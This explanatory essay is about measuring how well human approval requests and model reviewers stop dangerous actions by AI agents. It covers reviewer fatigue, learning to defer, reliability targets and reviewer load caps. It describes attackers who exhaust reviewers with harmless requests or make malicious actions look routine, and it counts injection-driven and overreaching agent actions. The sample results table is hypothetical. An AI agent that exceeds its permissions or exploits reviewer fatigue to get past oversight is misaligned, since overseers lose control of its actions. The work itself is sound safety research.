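Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions. The table compares four ways of handling them, using a model reviewer that misses 17.

| Defense | Refused by software | Run without asking | Sent to a person | Let through, perfect reviewer | Let through, 13.6% catch rate |
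|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 86 |
| Model refuses what it flags | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Model sends what it flags to a person | 0 | 17 | 83 | 17 | 89 |
| Model refuses what it flags, person reviews the rest | 83 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 15 |

Asking people about every action is safer only if they catch more than 83% of dangerous actions, compared with using a model reviewer that never asks. In general, they have to catch a share greater than 1 − m, where m is the model's miss rate.

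The 13.6% is the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, and the 17 misses match the rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on real overreach. Those tests used different dangerous actions, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but isn't a fair comparison. The break-even point also depends on the test. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands planted among the testers' prompts, so people would have to catch 89% to match it. On AmPermBench, where auto mode missed 81%, they would have to catch only 19%. Determining whether a person or a model is safer requires testing both on the same actions.

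At a 13.6% catch rate, sending flagged actions to a person is the worst of the four options, though it may seem more cautious than refusing them. The person approves 72 actions that the model would have stopped, but can also approve harmless actions that the model flagged by mistake. The last option lets through the fewest dangerous actions, but it spares people very few requests.

Many agents never ask before taking some dangerous actions. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) pairs 269 tools that can destroy data with 25 open-source applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, neither the application nor the tool's server enforces approval by default. With a wider set of 41 programs, the share is 74.9%. A more careful user makes no difference in these pairs, because the user never gets a request. The percentages depend heavily on which applications are in the sample, and they don't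 measure how often people use each combination. Safer defaults would close most of the gap but cause more requests or refusals.

A defense that refuses everything has an H of zero, so evaluators need a matching equation for harmless actions:

harmless actions lost = harmless actions refused by software + harmless actions sent to a person and refused

### When more requests make an agent less safe

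So far, the catch rate has stayed the same however many requests a person gets. Emre Turan drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a simulation study from June 2026. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run, and the others go to a person. Each outcome has a cost:

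| Label | Run without asking | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

The policy with the lowest total cost is to ask about almost everything, largely because of the costs chosen. Running one action that should be blocked adds 49 more to the total than sending it to a person, while not asking about any of the 42 safe actions saves only 42. Any threshold that runs even one action that should be blocked therefore has a higher total cost than asking about all 125 actions. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio than 50 to 1 would change the result.

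The cost table also treats every request as a success, as if the person never approved a dangerous action. A second simulation replaces this perfect reviewer with one who gets tired. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review before they start making mistakes. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

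Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions the guard should send to this reviewer. "Dangerous" here covers the 83 actions that needed approval or should have been blocked.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
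| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest escalation rate was between 64% and 72%, not 100%. At a capacity of 25, the guard sends 80 requests instead of 125. Some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is less tired when the others arrive, so fewer dangerous actions get through overall.

Fatigue alone can't produce this result, because even the most tired reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five. If the guard picked actions at random, each extra request would still increase the expected number of catches, and asking about everything would be safest. Asking less helps only if the guard's scores are accurate enough that the skipped actions are mostly safe. A company with a poor guard therefore can't assume that cutting requests will make its agent safer, even if its reviewers are exhausted.

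Turan assumed the fatigue curve, labeled all 125 actions alone, and tested no people. The three reviewers who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. The assumed reviewer is also far better than the people in Anthropic's experiment. Its catch rate never falls below 20%, while they caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Two thirds of the 125 actions are dangerous, so the 64% to 72% range isn't a target for a product. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, a guard of the same quality would probably do best with a much lower rate.

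Turan uses the same fatigue curve to simulate an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. The reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests. A strict guard that escalates 88% of routine actions turns 50 harmless actions into 44 requests, and by then the reviewer has a 40% chance of approving the malicious action. A guard that escalates 26% sends only 13 requests, and the reviewer is still fully reliable. Against this more lenient guard, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire, and about 250 to reach the maximum success rate of 80%. This assumes the guard always flags the malicious action. With the more lenient guard, an attacker could instead try to make the action look routine enough to skip review.

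### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Turan claims none of these mechanisms as new. They come from research on when a machine should hand a decision to a person. In selective prediction, which goes back to work by Chow in 1957, a model answers only if it is confident enough and leaves the other cases to somebody else. This method doesn't account for how accurate the other decision-maker is, so a model that is 70% sure may hand a case to a person who would be right only 60% of the time.

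Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the two. The software sends case x to the person if

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

Here P(… | x) means the probability given the details of case x. The basic rule assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, that the person has unlimited time, and that they are equally reliable all day. Later systems relax these assumptions.

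*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a fraud-detection system that accounts for unequal error costs and analysts' limited time. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. The system then assigns all the cases to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's capacity. Without the capacity limit, it might send every case to the best analyst. In tests with simulated teams of nine analysts, DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

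Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) add fatigue in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, which introduces a method called FALCON. They simulate a person who improves during a short warm-up and then declines. Only cases sent to the person add to their workload, by one unit each. In one of their image tests, the simulated person starts at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaks at 80% to 100% and eventually falls to 40% to 50%. The model is right about 65% of the time, so the person is more accurate at first and the model is more accurate later. FALCON learns to send the person the cases where they help most, and it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of human involvement.

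FALCON learns from assumed fatigue curves, but real people vary. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead tracks whether the person's recent answers were correct. The paper also gives some evidence that people become less accurate as they work. In a set of crowdsourced image labels, nine people who had passed the attention checks dropped by more than 10 percentage points in accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. The paper also cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. That decline meant more false alarms, not more missed cancers. A tired reviewer of agent actions might likewise start refusing harmless actions instead of approving dangerous ones.

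Applying these methods to approval requests raises two problems. They require knowing whether the person was right, but a user who approves a harmful action may never notice the mistake. The correct answer may also depend on what the user wants. A model can try to identify the same disease as a tired radiologist, but only the user may know whether the agent should delete a certain file. If the user is tired, waiting until tomorrow may be better than letting a model guess.

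### The cheapest policy that is reliable enough

An organization can also start from the reliability it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced READY, an evaluation method from Scale AI. The method searches for the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen reliability target, then tests that policy on new cases.

Their example is an agent that audits medical records. One task asks whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives an answer and a confidence level. Answers at or above a confidence threshold go through, and a clinician reviews the rest. If s is the share of answers that go through, p the share of those that are correct, and h the clinician's success rate, then

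reliability = s × p + (1 − s) × h

cost per case = cost of running the agent + (1 − s) × cost of one review

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system, aiming five percentage points above the target to allow for luck, and then applied that threshold unchanged to the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above the target, which was 76% in the main comparison.

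| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest clinician success rate at which the policy qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to qualify. Its confidence levels were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. By the formula, about 78% of the GPT-5.4 answers that skipped review were correct, compared with about 84% for Sonnet 5.

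The GLM-5.2 policy also failed the held-out test. It needed review for only 10.9% of cases, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target. Better clinicians couldn't have raised its reliability enough to pass, because they would have seen so few of its answers.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed clinician performance instead of having clinicians review cases. They set a 90% success rate for every case, regardless of its difficulty or how many cases came before it, and the same cost for every review. The cases that reach a clinician are the ones the agent was least sure about, so they may be harder and slower than average. If clinicians succeeded 75% of the time, the policy for Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but the one for GPT-5.4 would not. The method can use measured success rates and costs, and reporting the lowest acceptable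 reviewer success rate is a good way to expose an assumption hidden in most benchmarks.

Approval requests are harder to evaluate this way. The medical agent finishes its work before the review, so researchers can try many thresholds on the same saved answers. But refusing an action in the middle of a task changes what the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues note that the evaluator then has to run or simulate the agent again for each policy.

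### One score or separate figures

An evaluator who gives every outcome a value in the same unit can add the values into one score. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model checks drafts written by another model. The checker's instructions count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking the whole draft takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. If a missed error counted as only 2 hours, the chance would have to be above 22.5%.

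A single score suits a company that knows how much harm its own mistakes cause. It works badly for a published benchmark because readers weigh mistakes differently. Someone testing a hobby project and someone running a hospital's servers shouldn't have to give a deleted database the same weight. A benchmark that publishes the separate figures lets both apply their own weights.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring five aspects of human oversight: whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort it requires, and how well the situation recovers. Reporting these separately makes it harder to pick the best system, but readers can still narrow the choice. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes how to do this with accuracy and cost. The evaluator discards any system that another system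 beats on one measure and at least matches on the other, then discards any that fall below a minimum accuracy or exceed a maximum cost.

Some failures are too serious to be offset by successes elsewhere, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that an agent must meet whatever its average performance. For example, a payment agent that completes 99% of its tasks would still fail if it once sent money without a required approval.

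A curve is useful when a result depends on a budget or target. TCR@k gives one over the number of requests a user will accept, and READY gives one over reliability targets. A single point can mislead. Two other systems in the medical study, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had the same accuracy without review, and Qwen's confidence levels were more informative. But at the 76% target, Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to a clinician and MiniMax sent 33.9%. Qwen's confidence levels allowed only a few thresholds, and the nearest usable one gave 87.4% reliability, far more than required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across the full range of targets.

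### Checking the reviewers and limiting their load

A catch rate measured once can go out of date as reviewers get used to their work. Several proposals would have organizations monitor it continuously.

Decision times, edits and refusals are the easiest signals to collect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends that organizations reclassify an agent as more autonomous if the logs show that people approve by reflex.

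These signals are hard to interpret on their own. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as reviewers gained experience, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers could have become less careful, or the agents' code could have improved. Reviews also took longer, which a monitor that checks only for fast approvals would count as an improvement. The study suggests that a backlog is one possible reason, since the measured time may include time spent waiting for review.

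Planted test requests measure the catch rate more directly because the organization knows the right answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests also using real past cases. Experts first judge them with plenty of time, and reviewers then judge them under a normal workload. Comparing the two sets of answers gives an estimate of how many problems reviewers miss because of their workload.

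Organizations need enough dangerous test cases to measure the catch rate reliably. Jarmak gives an example with 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Planting more dangerous requests makes the measurement more precise, but it takes up reviewers' time and may make them more alert. The extra alertness is a benefit if the organization keeps planting requests, but if it stops after the test, the measured rate will probably be higher than the rate afterward.

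Where a model screens actions before a person does, testing should cover both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws in the agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This corresponds to H as a share of all dangerous actions, including those no person saw. The proposal also covers the time from an agent's action to the monitor's warning, from the warning to the review, and from the review to the repair. A sudden rise in warnings could lengthen the wait even if the monitors were accurate.

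Limits on reviewer load address the cause of the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines the load as

load = number of items × work per item

Someone who spends an hour a day on requests, at 8 seconds each, can answer 450 a day. If the number of requests doubles every year, halving the time per request offsets only one year of growth. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that better tools and more staff often just postpone the overload, and proposes a fixed cap with a separate procedure for work above it.

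That procedure determines how safe the cap is. If extra actions run without review, D_run goes up, and an attacker could use up the day's requests before attempting the real attack. If the software refuses them, the agent can't do legitimate work that needs approval. Slowing the agents down is safer but delays the work. Setting the cap requires knowing when reviewers start to miss more dangerous actions, and a cap doesn't help if they miss most of them from the start, as Anthropic's testers did.

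### A sample results table

Suppose researchers test two defenses on the same 500 ordinary tasks, in which the agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions. They also run 100 separate sessions, each with one planted dangerous action. Half of the planted actions come from prompt injections and half are overreach, and 30 of the 100 are irreversible. Real people answer the approval requests, but the software prevents the planted actions from doing damage.

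Defense A labels data and sends any action that fails its policy check to a person for approval. Defense B uses a model reviewer that blocks most of the actions it flags and escalates to a person only after repeated blocks.

| Measure | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 400 of 500 (80%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |
| Completed with no requests (TCR@0) | 60% | 76% |
| Completed with at most one request (TCR@1) | 70% | 77.6% |
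| Requests on completed tasks (HITL load) | 220 | 12 |
| Requests on failed tasks | 80 | 8 |
| Time people spent answering | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Harmless actions refused by software | 0 | 40 |
| Harmless actions refused by a person | 12 | 1 |
| Dangerous actions refused by software | 0 | 75 |
| Dangerous actions run without asking | 10 | 20 |
| Dangerous actions sent to a person | 90 | 5 |
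| Of those, approved | 36 | 2 |
| Total dangerous actions let through | 46 | 22 |
| From injections (attack success rate) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| From overreach | 26 of 50 (52%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Irreversible actions let through | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

A would score better than B on a benchmark that assumed a perfect reviewer, because it would let through 10 dangerous actions to B's 20 and it completes slightly more tasks. At the measured catch rate of 60%, however, A lets through more than twice as many as B. If the catch rate is the same for both defenses, A is safer only when reviewers catch more than about 88%. Readers can use the table to recalculate for other catch rates.

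The 100 planted actions are far more than the same amount of ordinary work would contain. If 5 in every 10,000 proposed actions were dangerous, A would let through about 2.3 during the 500 tasks and B about 1.1. Choosing B would then save 45 minutes of answering requests and prevent about one dangerous action, but it would also mean ten more unfinished tasks and 29 more refusals of harmless actions.

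A single score could favor either defense. If an irreversible action counts five times as much as a reversible one, A's harm score is 78 and B's is 70, so B looks safer. If it counts ten times as much, the scores are 118 and 130, and A looks safer. But the ranking changes because of a difference of only four irreversible actions out of 30, which could easily be chance. The researchers would need to plant many more irreversible actions before anyone should choose A for that reason.
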